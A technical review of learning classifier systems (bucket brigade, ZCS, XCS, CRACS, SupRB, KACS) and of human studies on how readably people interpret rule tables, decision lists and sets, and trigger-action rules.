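If each correct action earns 100, both rules earn 100 every time they act, because the exception keeps the default from acting when it would be wrong. Each rule's strength rises until its bid equals its income. Both bids therefore approach 100, and the default's strength approaches five times the exception's. The bucket brigade thus removes the bidding advantage that was supposed to keep the exception in control. If the system chooses between the rules at random, with odds proportional to their bids, the door will open about half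 the time when all four warning signs are present.

In the experiments reported in *Bid Competition and Specificity Reconsidered*, Wilson found that competition by bidding neither improved performance nor encouraged default hierarchies. The results also indicated that specificity should not affect how much strength a rule gives up. That fits the door example. If specificity counted in the bid but every rule gave up the same fraction of its strength, the two rules would settle at equal strengths, and the exception would keep outbidding the default five to one. Wilson reported that default hierarchies would form under a somewhat different algorithm, so exceptions themselves may not have been the problem. However, he used a simplified system and warned that the standard one might behave differently.

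### Chains that break

Long chains of rules were a recognised difficulty by the late 1980s. Riolo (1987) studied them in *Bucket Brigade Performance*, and Grefenstette (1988), in *Credit Assignment in Rule Discovery Systems Based on Genetic Algorithms*, addressed how to assign credit when many rules fire between rewards. In a 1989 critical review, Wilson and David Goldberg described chains as fragile as well as slow to learn, because the earlier rules tend to stay weaker however often the chain repeats.

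One reason they gave was that something can go wrong at each step, so an early rule is less likely to lead to a reward than a late one. If the robot's chain has a one-in-ten chance of breaking after each rule, OPEN settles at 900 instead of 1,000 and UNLOCK at 810. A rule ten steps before ENTER would settle at about 350. The other was that many sequences may lead into the same late rule, which then receives credit more often.

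One remedy was to shorten the chains, and another was to abandon the local payments. Wilson (1987), in *Hierarchical Credit Allocation in a Classifier System*, proposed arranging behaviour in modules, so that a sequence of a hundred actions could, for example, consist of ten chains of ten. The second remedy, profit sharing, records which rules have acted since the last reward and divides the next reward among them, so UNLOCK would gain on the first pass. According to *Hierarchical Chunking in Classifier Systems* (1994), this method needs more memory and more computation at peak times but typically performs clearly better. It was also the older idea, since Bull describes a similar record in CS-1, the first classifier system.

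The most detailed account of how chains fail comes from ZCS, Wilson's design without a message list, in which each rule maps the input directly to an action. The system adds up the strengths of the matching rules that recommend each action, then chooses an action at random, weighted by these totals. It later increases the strength of the rules behind the chosen action by an amount based on the strength of the rules that match the next input. One rule can affect which others match only by changing the detectors' readings.

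Cliff and Ross (1995), in *Adding Temporary Memory to ZCS*, tested this design at the University of Sussex on a simulated animal that, like Wilson's, looks for food and sees only the eight squares around it. In one test, it had to follow a winding path of 18 squares through trees. Every square on the path looked different and had only one correct move, so Cliff and Ross expected the task to be fairly trivial. To their surprise, ZCS could not learn it reliably. They then tried shorter paths, with ten runs of 10,000 trials on each:

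| Squares on the path | Performance |
|---|---|
| 6 | soon close to the best possible |
| 9 | temporary lapses |
| 10 | at the worst point, nearly as bad as before learning |
| 12 or more | at the worst point, worse than moving at random |
| 14 | only very rarely close to the best possible |

In one run on a path of 13 squares, the animal learned the route, then did worse than random movement for about 500 trials in a row.

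Cliff and Ross traced the failures to two causes that reinforced each other, the first of which was breeding. The animal starts each trial on a random square, so even if it always moves correctly on the path of 14 squares, it visits the square next to the food 14 times as often as the farthest one. ZCS also discounts the credit it passes back by a factor of 0.71 per step, so the rules for the nearest square receive about 85 times as much credit as those for the farthest. Because strong rules breed and weak ones disappear, the population of 400 fills with rules for squares near the food, until the system may have no rule left for a distant square. ZCS then creates a rule for that square with a random move, which is wrong seven times out of eight.

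The second cause was over-general rules. The correct move is south on the second square from the food and north on the seventh, but the two views differ in only two of the eight surrounding squares. A rule for moving south that ignores those two squares gains high strength near the food, then outweighs the weaker, correct rules at the seventh square. To a reader, this rule would look like a reasonable generalisation with an excellent score.

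To show the effect, Cliff and Ross trained rules on a four-square path and then examined how those rules would act on the 18-square path. On eight squares that the animal had never visited, the rules strongly recommended a wrong move. On the farthest square, they recommended the right move by luck.

These results show that removing the message list did not solve the problem of long chains, because the moves themselves still formed a chain. They don't rule out ZCS learning such a path, since Cliff and Ross deliberately kept the settings from their earlier tests. Bull reports that later researchers got optimal performance from ZCS on several well-known problems, though it was particularly sensitive to some of its settings.

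### From strength to accuracy

Wilson's next design, XCS (1995), changed what a rule has to do to survive. Each rule predicts the payoff from taking its action in a situation that matches its condition. The system also keeps an average of how far the prediction has been off. When the system takes the action and the payoff is R, it updates both numbers:

new error = error + β × (|R − prediction| − error)

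new prediction = prediction + β × (R − prediction)

Here β is a learning rate, such as 0.2. A rule counts as fully accurate if its average error is below a set tolerance, and its accuracy falls steeply once the error exceeds that tolerance. Its fitness is a running average of its share of the total accuracy among the rules that recommended the same action. The genetic algorithm chooses parents by fitness, so a rule that correctly predicts a payoff of zero can breed as readily as one that correctly predicts 1,000.

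This revived part of an idea Holland had dropped. CS-1 heavily penalised rules that predicted more reward than they obtained, whereas the bucket brigade credited rules for what they earned on average. Bull considers this perhaps the most significant change between Holland's two designs.

To choose an action, XCS combines the predictions of the matching rules that recommend it, giving more weight to fitter rules:

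prediction for an action = sum of (fitness × prediction) ÷ sum of fitness

Suppose the door controller receives a reward of 1,000 for a correct action and nothing for a wrong one. The rule 10### predicts 1,000 for opening the door and has a fitness of 0.9, while the default rule 1#### predicts 938 and has a fitness of 0.1. If both match, the combined prediction is 0.9 × 1,000 + 0.1 × 938 ≈ 994, since the fitness values add up to one.

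The default rule would probably not last long. It is right in fifteen cases out of sixteen, so if all sixteen are equally common, its prediction settles near 938 and is off by about 117 on average. If the tolerance is 10, XCS treats the rule as highly inaccurate. The five rules that control the door without a default can survive, since each gives the right action in every case it matches. XCS also keeps accurate rules about wrong actions, such as "IF 11111, opening the door pays 0". A complete map for the door therefore takes ten rules, while a default hierarchy takes two.

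In exchange, a person can check each of those ten rules separately. To test "IF 10###, opening the door yields a reward of 1,000", you only need to look at the matching cases in which the door was opened and see what reward followed. Adding another rule cannot make this prediction false. UNLOCK's strength of 500 could not be tested this way, because it depended on whether BLUFF was present. A rule's fitness in XCS is still measured relative to its competitors, but fitness affects breeding and voting, not what the rule predicts.

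Rules are less independent when rewards come only after several moves. XCS then updates a rule's prediction using the immediate reward plus the discounted best prediction for the next situation. If food is worth 1,000 and the discount is 0.71, a correct rule one move away predicts 1,000, a rule two moves away 710 and a rule three moves away 504. The estimate of 504 is good only if the system has learned what to do on the last two moves. Letting the animal finish the journey still tests the estimate, but an error may come from a later rule.

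XCS also favours general rules, as long as they are accurate. Rules breed with others that recommend the same action in the same situation. Wilson reasoned that if two rules are equally accurate, the more general one matches more situations and so gets more chances to breed. Over time, # should therefore spread to the positions that make no difference to the payoff. A reader can take a # in a well-trained XCS rule as some evidence that the digit is irrelevant, whereas in ZCS it could just as easily be a mistake that happened to be rewarded.

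The new design performed well enough to revive interest in the field. Bull reports that XCS could solve several well-known test problems optimally, and that Martin Butz later showed it could learn one class of logical functions in a reasonable time with high probability. Accuracy isn't always the better measure, though. ZCS outperformed XCS on some noisy problems, presumably because random payoffs make even the best rule look inaccurate.

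A system that is told the correct answer during training does not need to learn the reward for every wrong answer. UCS, a 2003 variant of XCS, keeps only rules with a high reward, which would leave five rules for the door. It learned faster than XCS on several tests. In practice, both systems produce rule populations much larger than the minimal sets in these examples, because they include overlapping rules and new rules still being tested. People who want to read these populations usually have to reduce them first.

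An XCS rule base is easiest to understand as a map from situations to predicted payoffs. Like ZCS, it has no message list, so it cannot run the pump. This loss may have mattered little in practice, because Forrest and Miller had found little sign that learning built internal chains even when a message list was available.

### Putting memory back

When Wilson introduced ZCS, he suggested a memory register of a few bits as a limited replacement for the message list. Each rule could test these bits in its condition and change them with its action. The register would keep its contents until a rule changed them, so the system would no longer have to repost a message every cycle to remember it.

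Cliff and Ross built this version and tested it in a small maze where two squares looked identical but needed opposite moves. With one digit of memory, the animal learned near-optimal routes. Without memory, it moved either way with almost equal probability on those squares, which was about the best it could do. Cliff and Ross then mapped the most likely moves for each value of the digit to find out what it meant. The digit had become a record of which side of the maze the animal had come from, although no single rule contained this meaning, as with "running" in the pump.

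A larger maze had four squares that looked alike but needed different moves. Two digits were enough to tell them apart. When Cliff and Ross allowed only one, the animal learned to take long detours. When it started anywhere in the southern half of the maze, even in the west, it always approached the food from the east, so that the digit had the right value when it reached an ambiguous square. The solution was ingenious, but a reader who looked at the rules one at a time would have seen only odd moves away from the food.

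The method does not scale easily. Each rule can set a digit to 0, set it to 1 or leave it alone, so eight digits allow 3^8 = 6,561 changes to the register. Combined with the coding of the moves, this gives 59,049 possible actions. A starting population of 400 rules can contain less than 1% of them. Adding memory made performance significantly worse in the tests on long paths. Cliff and Ross expected XCS to cope better with long sequences but did not test it. Bull reports that Pier Luca Lanzi and Wilson later developed the register for XCS and solved mazes in which different places looked the same.

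Other researchers restored connections between rules in different ways. In their review, Wilson and Goldberg had suggested linking rules into groups called corporations, and Andy Tomlinson and Bull had some success with this in XCS in the early 2000s. Richard Preen and Bull (2013) put the memory inside the rules by replacing the rules' usual contents with networks that feed back into themselves. The rules then don't need a shared memory, but to understand each one, somebody would have to trace a small network.

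In 1991, Rick Riolo built CFSC2, a classifier system that could look ahead. It kept the message list and could run for several cycles before acting. Tags distinguished messages about real events from messages about possible ones, and each rule had a separate score for how accurately it predicted what came next. In simple mazes, the system learned chains of rules that described the layout, even when there was no reward.

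Each rule in Wolfgang Stolzmann's Anticipatory Classifier System (1998) included a prediction, in the form "IF this is the situation and I take this action, THEN that will be the next situation". A person can test each rule separately by taking the action in that situation and seeing what happens. A planner can also chain the rules to explore a course of action before taking it, but every prediction in the chain has to hold. If each prediction is right 95% of the time and the errors are independent, a ten-step plan will go as predicted only about 60% of the time. A later version, ACS2, sometimes had trouble learning both an accurate model of its surroundings and the value of each action, so in 2003 Butz and Goldberg combined it with a separate set of rules that learned how valuable each situation was.

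## How can a large learned set of rules be made readable?

XCSF, an extension of XCS that predicts numbers, can learn hundreds or thousands of rules. Each rule has an interval for every input, so its condition is a box (a rectangle if there are two inputs), and the rule predicts with a linear formula inside that box. In *Investigating the Impact of Independent Rule Fitnesses in a Learning Classifier System*, Heider, Stegherr and colleagues (2022) trained XCSF on four sets of engineering data, including the strength of concrete mixes. The final number of rules averaged from 563 for the concrete to 2,253 for the output of a power plant.

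The boxes overlap, so one answer may depend on several rules. Suppose three rules match a concrete mix and predict strengths of 30, 34 and 50, with weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. XCSF outputs the weighted average, 35.2, which none of them predicted.

Many of the rules were probably unnecessary. The populations had grown to about the maximum size allowed, and XCSF had created most of the rules late in training, long after its error had stopped changing much. Heider and colleagues concluded that XCSF was stuck in a cycle of creating rules for uncovered inputs and deleting others to make room.

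### Removing rules

Systems such as XCS already remove some rules during training through subsumption. If an accurate, well-tested rule covers everything that another rule with the same action covers, the system deletes the narrower rule and increases the wider rule's count. For the door controller, "IF 10###, open" would absorb "IF 10#1#, open". In the XCSF experiments, subsumption had almost no effect, apparently because few rules lasted long enough.

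Compaction removes rules after training. Orhand, Collet and colleagues (2023), in *CRACS*, review several methods, starting with one that Wilson proposed in 2001:

1. Rank the rules, for example by fitness.
2. Add them to an empty set from the top until the set performs as well as possible on the training data.
3. Delete the rules that didn't improve performance when they were added.
4. Where the remaining rules overlap, keep those that match the most training examples.

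A related method, condensation, stops the creation of new rules and lets the system keep learning until the weak rules disappear. Pier Luca Lanzi reduced rule populations by about 94% this way, with very little effect on performance.

Compaction methods also differ in what they try to keep. Orhand and colleagues report that Yi Liu, Will Browne and Bing Xue compared several methods in 2021 and proposed two of their own. The two new methods look for every correct rule that no other correct rule subsumes, rather than the smallest set that solves the task. In the bank example, such a method would keep the redundant third rule, which lends to anyone with a home and a job, while a search for the smallest set would drop it.

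CRACS itself is a compaction method for anticipatory classifier systems, whose rules predict the situation that an action will lead to. It deletes a rule if another rule meets all of these conditions:

- It covers every situation that the deleted rule covers.
- It has the same action.
- It predicts all the changes that the deleted rule predicts.
- It is reliable, or at least as reliable as the deleted rule.
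- It has no recorded failures, or exactly the same ones as the deleted rule.

Some of these systems also have rules for sequences of actions. CRACS deletes such a rule if it predicts no change, as when a step forward is followed by a step back, or if the system has hardly tested the rule.

Orhand and colleagues tested CRACS on three systems in 23 mazes, where an action had a one-in-four chance of being replaced by a random one. CRACS removed up to 80% of the rules from one system, 55% from another and 28% from the third, though in four mazes it removed none of the first system's rules. The compacted rules still covered every change in the maze that the system had reliably learned to predict. The average number of steps to the exit changed significantly in only three of the 69 combinations of system and maze, rising by 14% in one and 4.6% in another, and falling by 4.8% in the third.

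These results are good, with some exceptions. Orhand and colleagues suggest that CRACS may have deleted some of the best action sequences because the system hadn't yet used them enough. CRACS also ignores the reward that a rule predicts, so it can keep an accurate model of the maze but make the system choose worse routes.

### What can go missing

A rule with little experience may be useless, or it may cover a rare situation. Suppose one visitor in a thousand shows all four of the door controller's warning signs. Deleting the exception rule reduces the controller's accuracy only from 100% to 99.9%, but the door then opens for the one visitor it should keep out. Nothing in Wilson's method favors keeping the exception if the training data include no such visitor. Even if they do, the method's last step might delete the exception, because the default rule overlaps it and matches far more examples.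 In their paper on assistants for factory operators, Heider and colleagues suggested adding rules from the operators' own troubleshooting guide to cover situations with too few training examples.

Individual answers can also change while overall accuracy stays the same. If compaction removes the rule that predicted a strength of 50, the weighted average for that concrete mix drops from 35.2 to 31.5, which may be closer to the truth or further from it. When the answer is yes or no, two versions of a rule base that are both 90% accurate can disagree on up to 20% of inputs if their errors don't overlap. Comparing the two versions' answers is therefore a better test of compaction than comparing their accuracy.

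The disagreements matter most if a company runs the full rule base but shows people the compacted one, because the explanations then describe a different system from the one in use. Heider and colleagues avoid this by using the compacted version both to make recommendations and to explain them.

### Mapping the rules

Another approach is to keep all the rules and summarise them in a picture. In 2012, Ryan Urbanowicz, Ambrose Granizo-Mackenzie and Jason Moore described a way to do this for genetic data, where a disease may depend on a combination of genes even if no single gene predicts it. Their method counts how often each pair of features appears together in the rules' conditions. It then draws each feature as a dot, with a thicker line between two dots when more rules test both. With 20 genes, the picture has at most 190 lines, even if there are thousands of rules.

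Some lines will be thick by chance, so Urbanowicz and his colleagues also trained the system on data with shuffled outcomes to see what chance alone would produce. On simulated data, their method identified the interacting genes, including when different genes mattered for different groups of patients. Such patterns would have been hard to find by reading the rules one at a time, because noise in the data also produces many meaningless rules.

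However, the map doesn't show what the rules conclude. A thick line would join genes A and B whether the disease required both variants or exactly one of them. Similarly, lines joining A, B and C could come from rules that test all three genes or from rules that test two at a time. The map is therefore better for deciding which rules to read than for predicting what the system will do.

### Looking for a few good rules

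SupRB, a system developed by Heider and colleagues, looks for a small set of rules from the start. It alternates between two phases. In the discovery phase, it creates rules and adds them to a pool, where they stay unchanged. In the composition phase, a genetic algorithm selects a subset of the pool, favouring subsets with low error and few rules.

During discovery, SupRB scores each rule without considering any other rule:

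score = (1 + a²) × accuracy × coverage ÷ (a² × accuracy + coverage)

Coverage is the share of the input space inside the rule's box. Accuracy is e^(−2 × error), where the error is the rule's mean squared error on the examples it matches. The setting a, usually 0.05, determines how much coverage matters. At that value, a rule with an error of 0.1 scores 0.82 if it covers half the input space, 0.80 if it covers a tenth and 0.27 if it covers a thousandth. Accuracy therefore counts most, unless the rule covers almost none of the input space.

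Many older systems evolve whole sets of rules and give each set a single score, so an improvement to one rule can go unnoticed if another rule in the set gets worse at the same time. In XCS, a rule's fitness depends on its competitors. A SupRB rule keeps the same score whatever else is in the pool, which makes the score easier to explain. (SupRB does tend to start new rules where its current selection makes large errors, so the other rules still influence where it searches.)

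Heider and colleagues ran SupRB and XCSF 64 times on each of the four datasets. The table gives averages. Always predicting the mean would give an error of about 1.

| What the system predicts | XCSF rules | SupRB rules | XCSF error | SupRB error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power plant output | 2,253 | 2.7 | 0.051 | 0.067 |
| Noise from an aircraft wing section | 962 | 26.4 | 0.115 | 0.190 |
| Concrete strength | 563 | 22.3 | 0.169 | 0.142 |
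| Energy needed to cool a building | 1,029 | 12.8 | 0.039 | 0.029 |

The XCSF counts exclude untested rules, which made up about 10% of the total. A more thorough compaction method might have reduced the counts much further, but most are designed for classification, not for predicting numbers.

XCSF was significantly more accurate on the first two datasets and SupRB on the last, while the difference for concrete was not significant. A statistical analysis of all four gave a 63% probability that SupRB is less accurate than XCSF, a 28% probability that it is more accurate and a 9% probability that there is no practical difference. Heider and colleagues concluded that SupRB should count as XCSF's equal. That seems generous, since the analysis was merely inconclusive about which was more accurate, and SupRB's error for wing noise was 65% higher. But SupRB was more consistent, whereas XCSF had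 some very bad runs on three of the datasets. SupRB also uses so many fewer rules that many users would probably accept a somewhat higher error.

One of SupRB's concrete models has 23 rules. The paper prints one, which matched 84 of the training mixes. For mixes within the rule's eight intervals, its formula predicts stronger concrete with more cement and weaker concrete with more water. This is useful, but the rule is long. It has 25 numbers, two for each interval and nine in the formula, so the whole model has 575. On average, each rule matched 54 of the roughly 770 training mixes, so about 1.6 rules matched each mix, and most predictions depend on only one or two rules. If two rules match, SupRB weights their predictions by each rule's experience and error, and the effect of adding water depends on both formulas.

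### Conditions that fit the data better

Boxes fit some patterns badly. For example, following a diagonal boundary between two classes takes a staircase of small boxes. More flexible conditions, such as ellipsoids or neural networks, can follow the boundary with fewer rules but are harder to read.

Shiraishi, Hayamizu and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Rule Representation With Four-Parameter Beta Distribution for Learning Classifier Systems*, let each rule adapt its own shape. A rule has four numbers for each input: the two ends of an interval and two shape parameters. If both shape parameters are 1, every value inside the interval matches fully, as in an ordinary box. Larger values make the match gradual. For example, if the interval runs from 0 to 1 and both parameters are 2, the degree of match is

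4x(1 − x)

This gives a full match at 0.5, but a degree of match of only 0.75 at 0.25 and 0.36 at 0.1. The system multiplies the degrees for all the inputs to find how strongly the rule matches, which affects how much the rule's vote counts.

New rules start as boxes, and the genetic algorithm then varies their shapes. If a rule with a gradual condition proves accurate, another procedure changes the condition on one of its inputs back to a plain interval and resets the rule's record, so that its accuracy is measured again in the simpler form. In a test with diagonal boundaries, the system used gradual conditions near the boundaries and mostly boxes elsewhere.

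In a comparison of ten kinds of condition on 25 datasets, this system had the best average rank for accuracy on new data and for the size of the rule base. Random forests and XGBoost, which both combine many decision trees, ranked above it for accuracy on the same datasets. The new system was significantly more accurate than a system with ordinary boxes on 17 datasets and less accurate on one. It also had fewer rules on 15 and more on six. Some of its advantage came from learning faster. On one artificial problem, the ordinary boxes reached 55% accuracy in the standard training time, but with six times as long they reached 97%, about the same as the new system.

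More flexible shapes didn't reliably reduce the number of rules, either. A system with only bell-shaped conditions had fewer rules than the new system on 13 datasets and more on 12. Gradual conditions also make a rule's influence harder to judge. With ten inputs, a match of 0.9 on each gives an overall match of only 0.35, so a reader who sees that every value fits well may overestimate how much the rule contributed.

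A rule with a few plain intervals can be misleading too. One rule learned from wine data has only two conditions and is easy to read, but it applies to very few wines because one condition requires the alkalinity of the ash to be between 28.35 and 28.66.

### One input per rule

Any system that divides the input space into regions has difficulty with many inputs. Dividing each of n inputs into m ranges produces m^n regions, and in the worst case each region needs its own rule. With five ranges per input, two inputs produce 25 regions and ten produce almost ten million. *Kolmogorov-Arnold Classifier Systems as Universal Approximators* (Shiraishi, Ishibuchi and Nakata, 2026) describes a system called KACS that avoids this growth by using rules that each take only one number as input.

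KACS is based on a theorem that Andrey Kolmogorov and Vladimir Arnold proved in the 1950s. It states that any continuous function of several inputs can be built from addition and functions of a single number. Multiplication is a simple example:

xy = (x + y)²/4 − (x − y)²/4

The right-hand side only adds, subtracts, and applies the function z²/4 to the results. For any continuous function of n inputs, the theorem allows the form

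f(x₁, …, xₙ) = Φ₁(z₁) + Φ₂(z₂) + … + Φ₂ₙ₊₁(z₂ₙ₊₁)

Each z is the sum of n inner functions, each of which takes one input. The Φs are the outer functions. There are n(2n + 1) inner functions and 2n + 1 outer ones, or 2n² + 3n + 1 altogether. KACS learns a separate small set of rules for each function. If each set needs m rules, the total grows in proportion to m × n² instead of m^n. For ten inputs and five ranges, the total is 1,155 rules instead of almost ten million.

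In practice the difference is smaller, because XCSF limits its population and can cover many regions with one box. On four artificial problems with ten inputs, XCSF ended with about 4,100 rules and KACS with about 1,400. KACS rules also have shorter formulas. Over eight problems, KACS needed 6% to 40% as many numbers in its formulas as XCSF. KACS's error on new data was significantly lower than XCSF's on five of the problems and not significantly different on the other three.

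Shiraishi and colleagues also proved that, with enough rules, KACS can approximate any continuous function on a bounded range of inputs as closely as desired. The proof shows that suitable rules exist, but learning may not find them. With 20 inputs and a limit of 6,400 rules, KACS had at most about seven rules for each of its 861 functions, and its error was several times that of XCSF. When both systems were allowed about three times as many rules, KACS had the lower error, and its formulas contained about 2% as many numbers as XCSF's.

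The rules could hardly be simpler. Suppose x is the price of an item and y is the number sold, so that xy is the revenue. Using the formula for multiplication, one of the outer rules could be

- IF z is between 1 and 1.2, THEN output 0.55z − 0.3.

Within this range, the rule closely approximates z²/4. But z is the price plus the number sold, a total that means nothing to a shopkeeper, and multiplication doesn't appear in any rule. KACS might also learn a quite different set of functions for the same task, because the theorem doesn't determine a unique set. For example, adding 5 to one inner function and subtracting 5 from another in the same total leaves every answer unchanged, so a curve's height has no meaning by itself.

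This design brings back chaining, because the outputs of the inner rules determine which outer rules match. It has only two stages and no loops, so it can't behave like the pump. But a KACS rule can't be tested separately, because its output is only part of the answer. KACS therefore has to score every active rule by the error of the whole system, whereas XCSF can compare each rule's prediction with the correct value. This makes a KACS rule's score harder to explain than a SupRB rule's, which is independent of the other rules.

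Shiraishi and colleagues compared KACS with published results for SupRB-ES, a version of SupRB, on six datasets:

| What the system predicts | Inputs | KACS functions | KACS rules | SupRB-ES rules | KACS error | SupRB-ES error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power plant output | 4 | 45 | 1,927 | 5.5 | 0.06 | 0.07 |
| Wing noise | 5 | 66 | 1,434 | 43.3 | 0.14 | 0.15 |
| Concrete strength | 8 | 153 | 1,416 | 42.1 | 0.14 | 0.15 |
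| Cooling energy | 8 | 153 | 1,014 | 20.1 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| Protein structure | 9 | 190 | 1,405 | 45.7 | 0.74 | 0.63 |
| Severity of Parkinson's disease | 18 | 703 | 3,564 | 38.8 | 0.21 | 0.31 |

The results come from separate experiments, so small differences in error mean little, but the difference in the number of rules is much too large for this to explain. SupRB's rules are longer, but its rule set is still smaller overall. On the concrete data, SupRB's 42 rules contain 25 numbers each, or about 1,050 in total, while the 1,416 KACS rules contain four each, or about 5,700 in total.

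KACS also uses far more rules for each prediction. Every prediction of concrete strength passes through all 153 functions, so at least 153 rules contribute to it, compared with one or two in the SupRB model with 23 rules. Simplifying the rules has moved much of the complexity into how they combine.

Shiraishi and colleagues claim only that KACS has a structure people can inspect, since each function is a curve that one can plot. They don't claim that it has better global interpretability than XCSF or SupRB, because understanding a prediction means tracing many interacting functions. Plottable curves are still an improvement on an unsorted list of thousands of boxes, and an engineer might spot an implausible jump in one. The researchers left tests with human readers for future work.

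## How well do people understand sets of rules?

Researchers who shorten a rule base usually judge the result by counting the remaining rules, conditions or numbers, which is easy but doesn't show what a reader can do with the rules. A few experiments have measured this by giving people a set of rules and asking them what the system would do.

### Tables, trees and rules

In *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule based predictive models*, Huysmans, Dejaeger and colleagues (2011) had inexperienced users solve problems using models written in four forms: decision tables, decision trees, ordinary IF-THEN rules, and oblique rules, whose conditions compare a weighted sum of inputs with a threshold. Those working from decision tables were significantly more accurate, faster and more confident, and participants also found tables the easiest to use.

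In a decision table, only one entry applies to any case, so the reader doesn't have to check whether another rule also matches. The result supports the ONCOCIN team's impression that tables are easier to read than lists of rules, though probably only for small problems, since complete tables grow quickly. The participants were also beginners, and practice might have narrowed the gap.

### Lists and sets

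In a decision list, the first matching rule gives the answer. Here is the start of one, slightly simplified, that a program learned from medical records:

- IF the patient has a respiratory illness, smokes and is 50 or over, THEN lung cancer.
- ELSE IF the patient is at risk of depression, THEN depression.
- ELSE IF the patient has a high body mass index and is 60 or over, THEN diabetes.

The diabetes rule lists two conditions, but it applies only to patients who match neither of the rules above it, so a reader has to consider six conditions. A patient can fail to match the lung cancer rule in three ways (no respiratory illness, not smoking, or being under 50), so a full description of the patients diagnosed with diabetes gets long. In a list of ten rules with three conditions each, the last rule depends on thirty conditions.

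A decision set has no order, so someone can read each rule separately as long as no patient matches two rules with different diagnoses. When a patient does, *Interpretable Decision Sets* (Lakkaraju, Bach and Leskovec, 2016) uses the rule with the best F1 score on the training data, which readers can't work out from the rule's text. An overlapping set gives readers less to remember than an ordered list, where they have to keep the earlier rules in mind, but unlike the list it may not show them which rule applies.

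A list can also take less reading than a set. When you diagnose a patient with a list, you can stop at the first rule that matches, but with a set you have to check every rule because others might match too.

Lakkaraju and colleagues tested both forms on 47 students from a data mining course at Stanford. Each student saw either a decision set of 12 rules or a decision list of 11, both learned from the same medical data. They wrote descriptions of the patients who have a particular disease, for two diseases, and answered ten true-or-false questions. A typical question was whether one could be absolutely sure that a smoker with a respiratory illness had lung cancer. (In other words, are those two facts a sufficient reason for the diagnosis?)

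| | Decision set | Decision list |
|---|---|---|
| Correct descriptions | 81% | 17% |
| Time for a correct description | 113 seconds | 397 seconds |
| Words in a correct description | 31 | 121 |
| Correct true-or-false answers | 97% | 82% |
| Time for a true-or-false question | 28 seconds | 36 seconds |

Students who had the list often forgot that the earlier rules excluded some patients. Some also mentioned the wrong disease, writing for instance that a patient without a lung cancer diagnosis was likely to have depression. With either form, some students described only one of several rules for a disease.

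The gap in correct descriptions is too large to dismiss, even with so few students. The times and word counts for the list are much less certain. After Lakkaraju and colleagues dropped the answers their two markers disagreed on, 84 descriptions remained. If half of these came from the list group, only about seven of that group's descriptions were correct.

The two models also differed in more than order. They contained different rules, and the program that learned the decision set was designed to look for short rules with little overlap. The list had no rule for two rare cancers. The questions also suited the decision set, because describing everyone with a disease is the hardest task to do with a list. None of them involved diagnosing one fully described patient, a task where the reader of a list can stop early.

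The experiment provides little evidence about sets with many conflicts. Across the datasets, Lakkaraju and colleagues needed either a default answer or a tie-break in at most 22% of cases. The 12 rules did not cover 13% of the patients in the experiment, who needed the default answer, so ties affected at most 9%.

Yarosh and Zave (2017), in *Locked or Not?*, asked people about a smart door lock with four features that could conflict over whether the door should be locked. Three rules resolved the conflicts. For example, people had to say whether the door was locked when someone had driven home with a lot of shopping and was still carrying it in five minutes later. Yarosh, in *87% of People Got This Question about Their Door Lock Wrong!*, reports that a lawyer came closest to getting every question right, but nobody did.

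Many participants assumed that the lock would default to staying locked, whatever the rules implied. The study was qualitative and meant to find the kinds of mistakes people make, so the 87% is not a good estimate for the general public. But the participants had only three rules for settling conflicts, and those rules were in front of them.

### What slows readers down

Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability*, varied the rules more systematically. They invented aliens, so that nobody could answer from prior knowledge. In one version the rules linked an alien's symptoms to suitable drugs, and in the other they linked its circumstances to the food it liked. Participants had three tasks:

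- Give a recommendation that follows from the rules.
- Check whether a suggested recommendation follows from them.
- Say whether changing one fact about the alien would make a right suggestion wrong, or a wrong one right.

Lage and colleagues recruited 900 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and analysed the answers of 367. Nearly all the others had failed the practice questions. The table shows how many seconds each change added to the time people took to answer correctly.

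| Change to the rules | Drugs | Food |
|---|---|---|
| one more intermediate concept | 6.0 | 5.9 |
| defining the concepts separately instead of writing them out | 13.0 | 7.9 |
| one more line (from 2 to 10) | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| one more term in each conclusion | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| one more repetition of the alien's features | 1.9 | 0.9 |

Lage and colleagues found a statistically significant effect of concepts in both versions, of length in only one, and of repetition in neither.

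An intermediate concept is a combination of conditions that may come up several times. The bank's rules might define "settled" as having a home and a job and then use "settled" in other rules, or they might repeat "a home and a job" each time. Lage and colleagues expected separate definitions to help because they shorten the rules, but people took 8 to 13 seconds longer with the definitions.

This is the closest the experiment comes to chaining, because the reader has to use one line to establish the concept before applying another. Lage and colleagues suggest that named concepts might be less of a burden if they were familiar or came up more often, and they cite work by Schmid and colleagues in which concepts that people recognised sometimes made them faster. A doctor knows what "compromised host" means before reading MYCIN's rules, but the experiment's readers had to learn what each label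 for an alien's symptoms meant.

None of the changes to the rules had a significant effect on accuracy. Lage and colleagues had told participants to put accuracy before speed, so people apparently coped with harder rules by taking longer. The type of question did affect accuracy. In the experiments on length, the odds of a correct answer were about a fifth as high when participants were asked about a changed fact as when they were asked for a plain recommendation. Someone who can work out one answer may thus have trouble saying how it would differ if a fact changed, and that is only a small part of understanding how the system behaves on all inputs.

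The main weakness is that the analysis covers fewer than half of the recruits, so the results describe people who could already handle logical rules after a short tutorial. Mechanical Turk workers also earn more per hour if they hurry.

Lage and colleagues point out that developers have worked to reduce overlap, although length and new concepts seem to matter more. This may not hold for every kind of overlap. Repeating a symptom gives the reader more lines to check, but when two rules contradict each other, the reader also has to know which one takes precedence. The lock study suggests that people find this hard.

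### Rules at home

The lists and sets above give one answer and stop, whereas home-automation rules keep acting as the situation changes. Brackenbury and colleagues (2019), in *How Users Interpret Bugs in Trigger-Action Programming*, showed 153 people a series of such rules online and asked them to predict what would happen. Half of the rules had one of ten types of bug, which involved control flow, timing or mistaken expectations. Most types of bug made the behaviour harder to predict correctly, possibly because readers predict what the rules were meant to do. However, the participants were reading somebody else's rules, and residents might do better with their own rules in a house they know.

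Timing causes trouble because a trigger can be an event, which happens at one moment, or a state, which lasts. Suppose a rule is "lock the front door if it is after 7 pm." If the system treats "after 7 pm" as an event, it locks the door once, at seven. A resident who comes home at eight and expects the door to lock behind them will leave it unlocked all night. The pump's stop button failed for a similar reason.

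Andrao, Treccani and Zancanaro (2025), in *Making trigger-action rules more comprehensible*, found that the words "if" and "when" did not help non-programmers understand the timing of a trigger. This fits the earlier results of Brackenbury and colleagues, and suggests that better wording would not easily solve the problem.

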